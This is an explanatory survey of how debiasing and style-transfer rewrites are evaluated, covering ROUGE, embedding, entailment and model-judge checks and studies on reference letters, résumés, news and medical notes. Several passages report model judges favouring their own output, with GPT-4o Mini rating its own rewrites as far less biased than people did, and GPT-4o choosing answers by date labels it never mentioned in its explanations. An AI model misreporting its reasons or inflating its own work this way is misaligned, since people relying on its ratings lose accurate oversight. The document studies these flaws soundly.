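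A model that gave these answers would accept the contraction and catch the lost "not", both of which ROUGE handles badly. But it would also flag the deletion of "male", because the nurse in the rewrite could be a woman and so the original no longer follows from it. An editor might want that deletion if the nurse's gender is irrelevant. Debiasing often removes information on purpose, so a good rewrite can easily fail this test.

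That may partly explain why entailment flagged more than half of the edits in Islam's study, while cosine similarity flagged 7% to 14%. Islam does not treat either figure as a count of errors.

The lower score also doesn't show which direction failed, much as F1 doesn't show whether a rewriter added or removed words. Deleting "male", which removes information, and adding "again", which invents it, both give low agreement. A developer could require only that the rewrite follow from the original. That rule would allow deleting "male" and reject adding "again", but it would also let a rewriter remove every achievement from a reference letter. It would also reject replacing "mothers" with "parents", because an event that suits mothers may not suit fathers.

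The contradiction score does not penalize most deliberate deletions, and it flagged only 3% to 10% of Islam's edits. However, it can miss invented details, because they usually do not contradict anything in the original.

### Asking questions about both texts

Another check has a model write questions about the content, answer them from each text, and compare the answers. For the nurse sentence, the model might write "Who did not follow the protocol?" and "Who said so?" If a rewriter has deleted "The manager said", the rewrite no longer contains the answer to the second question. Pauli and colleagues tested one such tool, QuestEval, which its developers designed for summaries and later extended to simplified text.

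A mismatch between answers points to a specific fact, which helps an editor more than a cosine of 0.87 does. But the method can find only the errors that its questions cover, and the models can make mistakes in writing or answering them. It also flags intended changes, such as when the answer to "Who was the company's event kid-friendly for?" changes from "the mothers" in the original to "the parents" in the good rewrite.

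### Telling the check what was meant to change

All of these checks compare an original with a rewrite, but whether an edit is right depends on what the editor asked for. Changing "mothers" to "parents" is correct if the editor wanted gender-neutral wording, but a mistake if the editor only wanted the spelling corrected. ROUGE, cosine similarity and BERTScore are calculated from the two texts alone, so each gives the same score in both cases.

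One partial solution is to mask the words that carry the style and compare the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this with cosine similarity, but the masked version agreed less well with human ratings than the unmasked version on all five of their tasks. Masking also hides the replacements, so the comparison cannot show whether "mothers" became "parents" or "children".

Pauli and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate how likely each word of the rewrite is under three different instructions: rewrite the original in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. They then calculate

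C = (1/n) × Σ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the rewrite. Each pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, given the original, one of the instructions and the rewrite's earlier tokens. A word counts as preserving content if it is likely under at least one instruction, so the formula uses the highest of the three probabilities. The logarithm heavily penalises a word that is unlikely under all three instructions. The best possible score is 0, and worse rewrites have more negative scores.

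Some invented probabilities show how the formula could separate the two rewrites of the kid-friendly event, if the first instruction asked for gender-neutral wording:

| Replacement for "mothers" | Style | Paraphrase | Repeat | Log of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parents | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.001 | −0.51 |
| children | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

ROUGE gives the version with "parents" and the one with "children" the same score, but if each of the other eleven words has a highest probability of 0.9, C is −0.14 for "parents" and −0.48 for "children".

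The method needs no training examples and runs on fairly small models. On the test set that Pauli and colleagues designed to make similarity scores fail, the 8-billion-parameter version correlated at 0.57 with human ratings of content, compared with 0.21 for QuestEval, 0.11 for BERTScore and 0.01 for cosine similarity. But on the sentiment headlines, its correlation was close to zero.

The formula has two other weaknesses. It averages over all the words, so writing "children" instead of "parents" in a 400-word letter would lower C by only about 0.01. It also scores only the words in the rewrite, so a letter that stops halfway could score well, whereas ROUGE recall would fall to about 0.5.

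A model judge can account for the intended change more directly. Pauli and colleagues gave theirs the original, the rewrite and the name of the new style, and instructed it that content unrelated to the style should ideally be kept. It rated meaning and style separately from 1 to 5. On the same test set, its correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the formula.

A model judge still needs specific instructions. If it is told only that the rewrite should make a professor sound more like a leader, it might accept the invented "effective teaching strategies" in Carmen's review as part of the requested change. Anyone checking a real reference letter would also need to tell the judge that the rewrite must not add achievements.

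### How stable are model judges?

Pauli and colleagues tried four versions of their judge's instructions, with small changes in wording or a request to explain the scores. On the new test set, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings stayed between 0.80 and 0.83. On an older set of rewritten reviews, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.36. The wording seems to matter most on tasks where the judge's scores already correlate poorly with human ratings.

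The choice of model can matter more. Mukherjee and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When rating how well English sentiment rewrites preserved content, Llama had a correlation of 0.24 with human ratings, below GPT-4's 0.42 and ROUGE-L's 0.39. A developer who replaces ROUGE with a small, cheap judge could get a less accurate check.

Islam's study shows that a model judge's ratings can change with the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. The judges rated the difference in framing between two messages from 0 (none) to 3 (large). Replacing one judge, Gemma 4, with another, Olmo 3.1, raised the average rating by up to 0.78, and rewording the instructions changed it by 0.04 to 0.27. Both changes were larger than the effects under study, which were about 0.01 to 0.03. Comparisons were more stable when one judge scored both versions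 in the same run, because a judge that rates everything too high does so for both. These ratings concern framing, but the same problem could affect a fixed pass mark for content, such as 4 out of 5.

Judges can also respond to factors unrelated to the text's quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reviews evidence that they are sensitive to the order of the answers and favour longer answers and their own output. Self-preference is a particular risk when the same model writes and checks a rewrite.

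Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of answers and asked six older models to choose the better one. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were reversed, but it never mentioned the dates in its explanations. A judge's stated reasons are therefore not a reliable guide to what influenced its score.

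### Learned bias in the checks

A check on debiased text should not favour one group, but *BERTScore is Unfair* tested learned measures on pairs of "he" and "she" sentences and found that they often score one pronoun higher. The researchers rescaled each measure so that its lowest score on the test was 0 and its highest was 100. The table gives two averages of the gap between the paired sentences' scores. The first ignores which sentence scored higher. The second takes this into account, so gaps that favour the stereotype and gaps that go against it can cancel out.

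| Measure | Average gap | Average gap after cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 27.08 | 7.92 |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 1.67 |
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 4.43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

MoverScore also matches words by their vectors. In one sentence about a nurse, it matched "she" with "nurse" but "he" with "the", so the stereotype in the language model directly affected the score. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, had the largest gaps. The researchers suspect that this training added further bias.

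Rescaling makes the gaps look larger than they would in raw scores. Much of the bias also does not consistently favour stereotypes, and MoverScore's gap falls from about 13 points to less than 2 when gaps in opposite directions cancel. This cancelling helps when comparing systems over thousands of sentences, but the score for a single reference letter could still change substantially with the person's gender.

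Developers can reduce these gaps. Replacing BERTScore's language model with one trained on text with swapped gender words cut the metric's average gender gap by 52% and hardly changed its agreement with human ratings of translations. Adding small trained components to one version of BLEURT reduced its gap from 30 points to 10, still far above ROUGE-1's 0.21.

In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) found similar problems in 11 measures that rate translations without a human reference text. Four of the measures were language models used as judges, including GPT-4o. They tested translations from English into languages that mark gender, such as Italian and German. When the English did not reveal someone's gender, most measures scored the masculine version above the feminine one. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, though part of that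 difference may be because the neutral versions sometimes needed more rewording.

In another test, an earlier sentence revealed the person's gender. GPT-4o failed to score the correct form higher 44% of the time, and about 2.6 times as often for women as for men. Zaranis and colleagues found that when a system discarded translations below a set score, it discarded feminine versions more often than equally valid masculine ones. A debiasing tool with a similar check might reject the neutral wording its users asked for.

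The evidence on whose views judges reflect is also discouraging. *BiasScope* (2026), a paper on automatically detecting bias in judges, includes preferences for particular pronouns and names in its starting list of social biases. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested a possible remedy, asking a judge to answer as a member of a particular group, and found that it apparently had little effect on average, though the effects differed between groups.

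Plain word counts avoid this problem, but METEOR, an overlap score that also matches synonyms, does not. Its average gap in the tests on race was 2.79 points, slightly more than BERTScore's 2.59.

Even ROUGE is not neutral when the reference text is biased. If the original says "he" about an unknown engineer, a rewrite that keeps "he" scores higher than one that uses "they". ROUGE has not learned any stereotypes, but it gives higher scores to text that repeats those in the original. This preference is easier to predict than the bias in a learned measure, because anyone can calculate its size from the words that changed.

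### How MBIAS measured retained context

In *MBIAS*, Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) of the Vector Institute, which later built UnBias-Plus, tried checking content without word overlap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite biased and toxic text, using 8,500 biased texts, mostly from news and social media. GPT-4 wrote a neutral version of each, and 12 volunteers reviewed and corrected them.

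To measure content, they used a set of model-based scores called DeepEval. Two of the scores were:

- Knowledge retention = texts with no lost knowledge ÷ all texts
- Faithfulness = truthful claims ÷ all claims

These scores were designed for chatbots that answer questions from retrieved documents, so the researchers supplied the original text as the document. Retention is meant to catch lost facts and faithfulness invented ones, a division similar to ROUGE's recall and precision. Both depend on a model correctly identifying the facts and claims, and neither formula allows for content the editor meant to remove.

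| Rewrites | Biased texts | Knowledge retention | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral versions approved by reviewers | 17.4% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Untrained Mistral, shown two examples | 6.6% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| MBIAS | 9.5% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The model classed 32.2% of the texts as biased before they were rewritten. MBIAS had the best content scores, higher even than those of the human-approved versions it was supposed to imitate. Either it improved on its training examples or the scores measured something other than what the reviewers were looking for, and the scores alone cannot show which.

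Three people also rated 200 of the rewrites from 1 to 5 for several qualities, including how well each kept the core meaning. Some of the published examples got surprisingly high ratings. In one, a commenter had called the US president "a seven-year-old". MBIAS turned the insult into a remark about "a young leader" and added a sentence about emerging superpowers, and the raters gave this rewrite 4.3 for content.

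Another original said "Women just aren't good at science". The rewrite began "Women may face challenges in the field of science" and went on to praise their contributions. It got 4.9 for content, although the two texts share only the words "women" and "science" and have a ROUGE-L F1 of about 0.12. The low ROUGE score correctly shows that little of the wording survived. It is harder to say whether any content was lost, because the original's only claim was the biased one.

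## Does removing bias have to cost content?

Removing bias from a text almost always lowers its overlap with the original, because some words have to change. It removes information only if the biased words also conveyed some. Changing "chairman" to "chair", for example, loses nothing about the person's job. But removing the bias from "Women just aren't good at science", the comment that MBIAS turned into praise, means dropping the only claim in the sentence.

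### The cost in overlap

Suppose that a share *b* of a text's *n* words is biased, and an ideal editor replaces each of those words with one new word. The other *n*(1 − *b*) words stay in the same order, so they form the longest common subsequence. Both texts have *n* words, so recall, precision and F1 are all the same:

maximum ROUGE-L = *n*(1 − *b*) ÷ *n* = 1 − *b*

A rewriter who replaced 14 of every 100 words one for one, about as many as the Wikipedia editors revised, could score at most 0.86 on ROUGE unless some of the new words happened to match words elsewhere in the original. This limit applies even if the rewrite loses no information.

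The limit changes if the editor uses more or fewer words. If *k* words replace each biased word, the rewrite has *n*(1 − *b* + *kb*) words, and

F1 = 2(1 − *b*) ÷ (2 − *b* + *kb*)

These are the results when a tenth of the words are biased:

| Edit to each biased word | *k* | Maximum ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0 | 0.95 |
| Replace it with one word | 1 | 0.90 |
| Replace it with three words | 3 | 0.82 |

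Deletion gets the highest ROUGE score, although it is the edit most likely to lose information. Replacing a label with an explanation gets the lowest score.

Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) made a similar objection to BLEU in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*. They masked or removed the style words before comparing the texts, as Mukherjee and colleagues later did. To find those words, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, then listed the words with the most weight.

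In one example, a system turned "the girls up front incompetent" into "the girls up front are amazing". ROUGE-L is 0.73 for the full sentences. Masking "incompetent" and "amazing" with the same placeholder raises it to 0.91, and the only remaining difference is the added "are". Masking also raised human raters' agreement on content from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 to 0.30, which is still low (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

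Masking works only if each word carries either style or content, which Mir and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. "Incompetent" carries both, since it expresses annoyance and specifies what was wrong with the staff.

Some reported trade-offs may come largely from how content is scored. *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text* (2020) concludes that a system cannot make a style stronger without losing content, but its content score averages the vectors of all the words in each sentence, including the style words. Replacing a style word will usually lower that score even if the sentence keeps every fact.

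### Words that carry both bias and information

In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues had native speakers rewrite toxic sentences in five languages while keeping the meaning. The annotators could skip sentences they thought nobody could rewrite, and they skipped many.

| Language | Toxic sentences | Rewritten | Share |
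|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |

The shares are rough because the Chinese team had already filtered out comments that were mostly toxic words, and some teams may have stopped once they had the 1,000 pairs per language that the researchers used. Still, the pattern makes sense. The project dealt with vulgar wording, and a German who swears about a terrible year is still complaining if the rewrite calls it a "bad" year, whereas a comment that is only an insult has no other content to preserve.

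Most biased text is less extreme, and the question is how much biased wording an editor can remove without losing useful information. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured this by deleting words from job applicants' résumés. Their data included 709,000 résumés that applicants had sent to eight American IT firms, each applicant's gender, and whether the firm had called them back. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, education and skills, so that a model could not use occupation to predict gender.

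The researchers deleted names, words such as "waitress", and hobbies. Then they deleted the words that best predicted gender, from the top 100 up to the top 40,000. To measure how much gender information was left, they calculated the probability that a model would correctly tell a random woman's résumé from a random man's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was 0.82 after the first round of deletions, 0.72 after they removed another 10,000 words, and 0.54 after 40,000.

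A second model predicted which applicants would get a callback. Its predictions got worse only after the gender score had fallen to about 0.7. The words that predicted gender may explain why. An IT firm can usually do without "fantasy", which pointed to a man, or "skincare", which pointed to a woman. But "forklift" and "receptionist" also predicted gender, and deleting them can remove a job from someone's work history.

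Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender model after each deletion. A retrained model might have found other clues, so the harmless deletions may have hidden gender less well than they seemed to. The later losses are also ambiguous, because the callback model learned from the firms' past decisions. If recruiters had favoured one gender, a model that could no longer detect gender would predict their decisions less well even if the text had lost no useful information.

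### Does the rewrite still support the same decision?

Replacing a word can keep information that deleting it would lose. He and colleagues designed DEPEN, the system that rewrote the sentence about the popular student, to find replacements automatically. It dates from 2021, and its models have little more than 100 million weights, very small by today's standards.

In the first of DEPEN's two steps, a classifier learns to predict gender from single sentences. The classifier gives each word an attention score, which roughly indicates how much the word influenced the prediction, and DEPEN masks the highest-scoring words. The researchers tried masking 10%, 20% and 30% of each sentence and found that the percentage made little difference.

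In the second step, a language model that has learned to fill such gaps writes a complete sentence. As it writes, the program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal values so that the sentence looks equally likely to describe a man or a woman. With two genders, it tries to minimise

L = −½ × [log p(woman) + log p(man)]

where each p is the probability that a classifier assigns to that gender. If the classifier is 90% sure that the sentence describes a woman, L is 1.20. If it gives each gender 50%, L is 0.69, the lowest possible value. Between adjustments, the language model generates text in the ordinary way, which keeps the sentence fluent.

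He and colleagues tested DEPEN on 29,170 reference letters for 18,865 applicants to a graduate programme in computer science at the University of California, San Diego. The data included each applicant's gender, nationality and admission decision. The researchers used 22,201 letters to train classifiers and kept the rest for testing.

| Text | Accuracy of gender classifier | BLEU against the original | Accuracy of admission classifier |
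|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| Fixed replacement rules | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.633 |
| System trained to fool a gender classifier | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.582 |
| DEPEN without neutralising | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.617 |
| DEPEN without masking | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.587 |
| DEPEN | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.630 |

For gender, an accuracy near 0.5 is best because the classifier then does no better than chance. BLEU here counts matching sequences of up to four words, so ROUGE-L would usually be higher.

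The last column shows how well the admission classifier predicts from the text whether the university accepted the applicant. The classifier played no part in the rewriting. If it does as well on the rewrites as on the originals, whatever the letters revealed about an applicant's chances has probably survived, even in different words, which overlap does not count.

One letter called a student's personal qualities "adorable", which the gender classifier associated with women. DEPEN changed the word to "praiseworthy", and the system trained to fool a classifier changed it to "third". Both replacements reduce the overlap by one word, although only "praiseworthy" is still a compliment.

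DEPEN hid gender almost completely and lost almost no admission accuracy, although its BLEU score fell by more than a third. The system trained to fool a classifier changed even more of the wording and lost five points of admission accuracy, yet gender remained as easy to detect as before.

High overlap was no better as a guide. When the aim was to hide nationality, the fixed rules scored 0.997 on BLEU, but the classifier still identified nationality correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 74.9% on the originals. The rules barely changed the text. They deleted country names, most of which the researchers had already masked, and replaced a few phrases typical of one group, such as "solid foundation" with "understanding".

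Those few edits lowered admission accuracy from 0.674 to 0.635. DEPEN changed more of the text, with a BLEU score of 0.54, but lowered accuracy less, to 0.649. The replaced phrases may have mattered for admission, but such a large drop from so few edits suggests that the measure is noisy. DEPEN was also less successful with nationality than with gender, since the classifier still identified the correct group out of four 52% of the time.

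DEPEN was used on a set of book reviews to hide whether each book was a mystery or a children's book. It reduced the accuracy of the genre classifier from 0.76 to 0.59, but a classifier that predicted the reviewer's rating also got worse, from 0.655 to 0.617. What people like about a book often depends on its genre, so information about genre and rating may be hard to separate here.

Admission accuracy has other limits. It was only 0.632 on the original letters, so a rewrite could lose a lot of detail without lowering it much. It also doesn't detect errors that have no bearing on admission. In the sentence with "adorable", DEPEN replaced "Her" with "Heragur's", an invented name, but a letter about the wrong person could still lead to the right prediction. He and colleagues warn that debiasing may remove meaningful information, and recommend that the letter's author or a neutral third party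 check the result.

### Three strengths of debiasing

With a newer language model, a developer can make the instructions stricter and see how the content changes. Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) did this with crime reporting in *Neutralizing the Narrative*. They collected more than 30,000 articles from five American news outlets and used GPT-4o Mini to find paragraphs with racial bias and rewrite them under three prompts.

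The first prompt asked the model to remove racial bias and emotional language while keeping the facts. The second also told it to paraphrase biased quotations. The third, stricter prompt told it to avoid any reference to race, ethnicity or religion when describing negative actions. Five people judged each rewrite for bias and for similarity to the original. GPT-4o Mini also judged the bias, and an embedding model measured cosine similarity.

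| Prompt | Extreme bias fully removed, according to people | Extreme bias fully removed, according to GPT-4o Mini | Similarity rated by people (−2 to 2) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.1% | 74.4% | 0.629 | 0.871 |
| Second | 44.2% | 72.0% | 0.712 | 0.837 |
| Third | 44.8% | 86.4% | 0.643 | 0.797 |

For moderately biased paragraphs, people detected no remaining bias in 55.2%, 55.4% and 56.4% of the rewrites, while GPT-4o Mini detected none in 84.4%, 84.8% and 90.0%.

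People rated the second prompt's rewrites as less biased than the first's and slightly closer to the originals. Cosine similarity instead fell with each stricter prompt, which suggests a steady loss of content. The difference in rated similarity is small for a scale four points wide, so it is weak evidence that the second prompt kept more content, but there is no sign in the ratings that it kept less.

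The third prompt probably removed information that mattered. In one of its examples, the model is supposed to write "The individual made inappropriate comments" instead of reporting that the person used racial slurs against a particular group. Readers can no longer tell that the comments were racist or who the target was, which may be why the incident was in the news. This example conflicts with the prompt's instruction to preserve core events and verified facts.

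Kuo and colleagues had in mind people who are sensitive to biased language in general, including in quotations. Such readers might gladly give up the detail, but an editor who needs an accurate record of a hate crime could not do without it.

People judged that the third prompt fully removed extreme bias only 0.6 percentage points more often than the second. The improvement was 14.4 points when GPT-4o Mini rated its own rewrites. A developer who relied on the model's ratings would probably have chosen the third prompt and lost information for a benefit that readers barely noticed.

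### When the fair version contains more

Sometimes the biased wording has replaced a fact. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied stigmatising language in medical notes. Clinical experts wrote a neutral patient note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then made stigmatising versions by replacing up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with language that expressed doubt about the patient, blamed him or portrayed him as unpleasant.

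In the stigmatising note on sickle cell disease, the patient "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" (emergency department). In the neutral note, he "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" and typically needs opioid medication for them in the ED. The stigmatising passage has eight words, and the neutral one has 19 if the software splits "8–10" in two. The longest common subsequence is "in ED", so recall is 2/8, precision is 2/19, and F1 is 4/27, or 0.15.

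The neutral passage is an almost complete rewrite, so it would score low on ROUGE, but it is far more useful to a doctor. It explains why the patient comes to the ED, how often, and what treatment he needs, while the stigmatising version makes him sound like an addict.

Other pairs from the study show how differently fair and unfair wording can relate:

| Stigmatising | Neutral | ROUGE-L | Change in the facts |
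|---|---|---|---|
| is insisting that his pain is "still a 10" | still has 10/10 pain | 0.29 | None |
| poor effort with range of motion testing | range of motion testing is limited by discomfort | 0.53 | Discomfort, not lack of effort, is the cause |
| frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early | sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed | 0.15 | "Frequently" becomes "sometimes" |

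The first pair has a low score although the pain is equally bad in both versions. The second has the highest score, but its two versions give different explanations for why the test went badly. A reader with only the stigmatising note could not know which explanation was right.

Post-hoc rewriting cannot restore facts that the original passage omits. The stigmatising passage does not give the number of pain crises, so a model that saw only that passage could add a number only by making one up. Huang and colleagues therefore told models to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. A model following these instructions might write that the patient "takes opioids regularly and is in our ED frequently". That sentence scores 0.59 on ROUGE-L against the stigmatising passage, about four times the neutral version's score, but it still omits the pain crises.

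The researchers gave the notes to nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them to choose one of four treatments. For sickle cell disease, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a high dose of the opioid hydromorphone. All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when given stigmatising notes. Even one stigmatising sentence affected the choices, and more sentences had a larger effect.

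Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the model that had shown the most bias for each condition. They had the model either reason step by step before choosing a treatment, or rewrite the note in neutral language and choose based on the rewrite. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and rewriting helped less. Neither did much to improve the models' stated attitudes to the patients, such as respect and empathy.

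The researchers conclude that the models are bad at recognising stigmatising language even though it influences them. Missing facts could also be part of the explanation. The study aimed to change only the framing and kept vital signs and laboratory results the same, but the stigmatising sickle cell note also omitted the number of pain crises and the reason for the visits. Because additions were banned, no rewriter could have restored those details. To separate the two explanations, clinicians could rewrite the stigmatising notes under the same ban, and the researchers could check whether the models' choices improved.

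### Is the trade-off inherent?

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if two groups have different rates of some outcome, hiding which group a person belongs to forces a model to make at least a minimum number of errors when it predicts that outcome.

Suppose that a university admitted 60% of men and 40% of women, and a model has to predict the decisions from letters that contain no information about gender. The model must then predict admission for the same share, *q*, of each group. Its error rate is at least |0.6 − *q*| for men and |0.4 − *q*| for women, and these add up to at least 0.2 for any *q*. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out, at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the gap in admission rates, or 10% here.

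The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on most rewriting. The admission classifier in the DEPEN study was wrong about 37% of the time on the original letters. A minimum error rate of 10% would not have affected it, so under the theorem, DEPEN could still have hidden gender with almost no loss. The limit would matter much more for a model that was nearly always right.

The theorem also concerns predicting past outcomes, which is different from keeping the facts in a text. If the university had admitted fewer women because of prejudice, a model that failed to reproduce the gap would be less accurate but fairer. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) makes a similar argument about apparent trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Accuracy measured on biased data is itself biased, and on fair data, fairness and accuracy might improve together.

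*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites several studies in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy, some by collecting more data and others by correcting for bias in the data they had. For a medical note, collecting more data could mean giving the rewriter the patient's full record. The rewriter could then replace "in our ED frequently" with the actual number of pain crises, without inventing anything.

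Much of the lost overlap also comes from careless methods. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 neutralise Wikipedia text, the results depended heavily on which of the four prompts they used:

| Method | Told to change only what was necessary? | BLEU against the editors' version | Share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise first | No | 0.23 | 89% |
| Criticise first | Yes | 0.44 | 82% |
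| Direct | No | 0.48 | 77% |
| Direct | Yes | 0.64 | 67% |

The versions closest to the editors' wording also missed the most words that the editors had removed, which suggests a trade-off between keeping content and removing bias. But readers preferred the two restrained versions to the editors' edits about equally often, even though the one produced by criticising the text first had removed more of the words the editors objected to.

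Some of the extra rewriting did not reduce bias. In one case, an editor had objected to calling a photographer "noted", and the version that criticised the text before rewriting it replaced the word with a long phrase that was just as biased.

A better model can also remove more bias while preserving content better. The larger of the two models that Radwan and colleagues tested removed slightly more bias than the smaller one and fabricated less. This doesn't show what would happen if the larger model were pushed to remove even more bias, and at some point it would presumably start to lose facts. But removing more bias has to mean losing content only once a system has stopped making unnecessary changes. GPT-4 was far from that point, since it made more than three times as many changes as the Wikipedia editors.

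## What happens when a rewrite must pass a ROUGE threshold?

Most of the studies so far measured overlap after a system had finished rewriting. A developer can also use ROUGE before accepting a rewrite, by setting a minimum score it must reach to replace the original. Islam's study applied such a threshold to climate messages and then checked the accepted rewrites in other ways, so it gives some idea of what kinds of rewrites pass.

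### Messages for different audiences

The messages come from an earlier experiment. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write a total of 1,320 messages encouraging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each prompt asked for 50 words and specified a theme, such as patriotism, and the audience's gender, age group and US region.

These make 660 pairs that differ only in the gender of the audience. For age, there are 330 sets of four messages, with one message for each age group. Each set contains six possible pairs, which gives 1,980 pairs.

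To measure how forceful a message is, Islam devised the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), which a program calculates from word lists and grammar:

PBI = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

Agency is the number of high-agency verbs minus the number of low-agency verbs, divided by the total of both. Certainty is calculated the same way, using words such as "will" and "must" minus hedges such as "might" and "can". Both scores run from −1 to 1. GPT-4o's messages averaged 0.56 when the audience was male and 0.33 when it was female. The gap was smaller for Llama, and for Mistral it could have been chance.

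### The acceptance rule

In the later study, Islam tried to make the two messages in each pair more alike in tone. Different models did the rewriting, the selecting and the evaluating:

| Role | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Edits one message to bring its tone closer to the other's |
| Selection judge | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Rates the pair before and after each edit |
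| Evaluator | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Rates the final pairs |
| Second evaluator | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | Rates the same final pairs |

The judge and the evaluators rated how much the two messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, pressure to act and warmth, each from 0 (no difference) to 3 (a large difference). The framing gap is the average of these four ratings. The models also separately rated the overall difference in style.

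An edit replaced the original only if it met all of these conditions:

- The selection judge's framing gap became smaller.
- The difference in PBI between the two messages grew by no more than 0.10.
- ROUGE-L between the original and the rewrite was at least 0.60.
- Token overlap, a second count of shared words, was also at least 0.60.
- The rewrite was between 0.80 and 1.25 times as long as the original.

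*AMEND* (2026), which describes a system for removing toxic language, sets fixed minimums of 0.72 for meaning and 0.70 for fluency so that a rewrite can't make up for lost content by scoring well on something else. Rewrites that pass are then ranked by 0.55 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.30 × meaning + 0.15 × fluency. Without the minimums, a sentence on a different subject with no toxicity, perfect fluency and a meaning score of only 0.1 would get 0.55 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.73. It would rank above a faithful rewrite with a toxicity of 0.4 and scores of 0.8 for meaning and fluency, which would get 0.69.

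### What a threshold of 0.60 allows

Islam's rule specifies only "ROUGE-L", but it probably uses F1, since an appendix on the later checks specifies F1. If a rewriter only deletes words, F1 falls below 0.60 once fewer than 3/7 of them are left, so the ROUGE-L threshold alone would allow it to delete 57% of a message. The threshold would also allow it to keep every word and more than double the length. The length limits are stricter. They allow a rewriter to delete up to a fifth of the words or add up to a quarter, and F1 is still 0.89 at either limit. The ROUGE threshold therefore never rejects a pure cut or a pure addition that the length limits allow.

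The threshold matters when the rewriter replaces words. If the original has *n* words and the rewrite has *m*, F1 is at least 0.60 when the longest common subsequence has at least 0.3(*n* + *m*) words. For a 50-word original, that means:

| Length of rewrite | Words it must keep, in order | Original words it can lose | New words it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
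| 62 | 34 | 16 | 28 |

A rewriter can therefore replace 40 of every 100 words. If the rule used recall instead of F1, all three rewrites would have to keep 30 words, so the choice of measure makes only a modest difference here.

A threshold that allows 20 new words in a 50-word message leaves plenty of room for the errors in the nurse example, such as a lost "not" or a changed name, each of which affects only a word or two.

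Two accepted rewrites show how poorly the ROUGE score separates good edits from bad ones. In the first, the rewriter changed "you've seen America grow & glow" to "witness America's growth and glow" and "United, we shine" to "Together, we shine", and made a few similar changes. The message still addresses the same women and asks for the same thing, and it did well on the embedding and entailment checks. Its ROUGE-L score, calculated by hand, is 0.67, so it only just passed.

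The second message began by addressing "young women" in the Southeast and urging "pro-energy adoption". The rewrite changes these phrases to "senior women" and "pro-energy policies", so it is aimed at the wrong age group and asks readers to back a policy instead of changing their own habits. The first three sentences still score 0.82 on ROUGE-L because most of the other words are the same.

The rewriter seems to have taken both changes from the other message in the pair, which addressed senior women and promoted pro-energy policies. It had been told to match that message's tone, keep the claims of the message it was rewriting and add no demographic references. The rewriter has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model might follow such instructions better, but the ROUGE threshold did not catch the mistake.

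Islam does not define token overlap, but the first example helps narrow down how it is counted. Under the Jaccard index, replacing 40 of 100 different words with new ones would score 60/140, or 0.43, and fail. But the accepted message about America's growth scores only about 0.53 on that index, so it would fail too. The rule therefore probably uses a more lenient count, and if so, the 40% limit holds.

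### What the later checks found

Islam then ran the embedding and entailment checks on every accepted edit. Depending on the policy for choosing edits, between 58.5% and 66.5% of them were flagged by at least one check. Nearly all of the flagged edits had low mutual entailment, meaning at least one text did not clearly follow from the other. The cosine and contradiction checks flagged far fewer.

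The message that changed from young to senior women passed the embedding check, with a cosine similarity of 0.886 against a cut-off of 0.80. The entailment model detected the change that ROUGE and the embedding check had missed, giving the message an entailment score of 0.002 and a contradiction score of 0.995.

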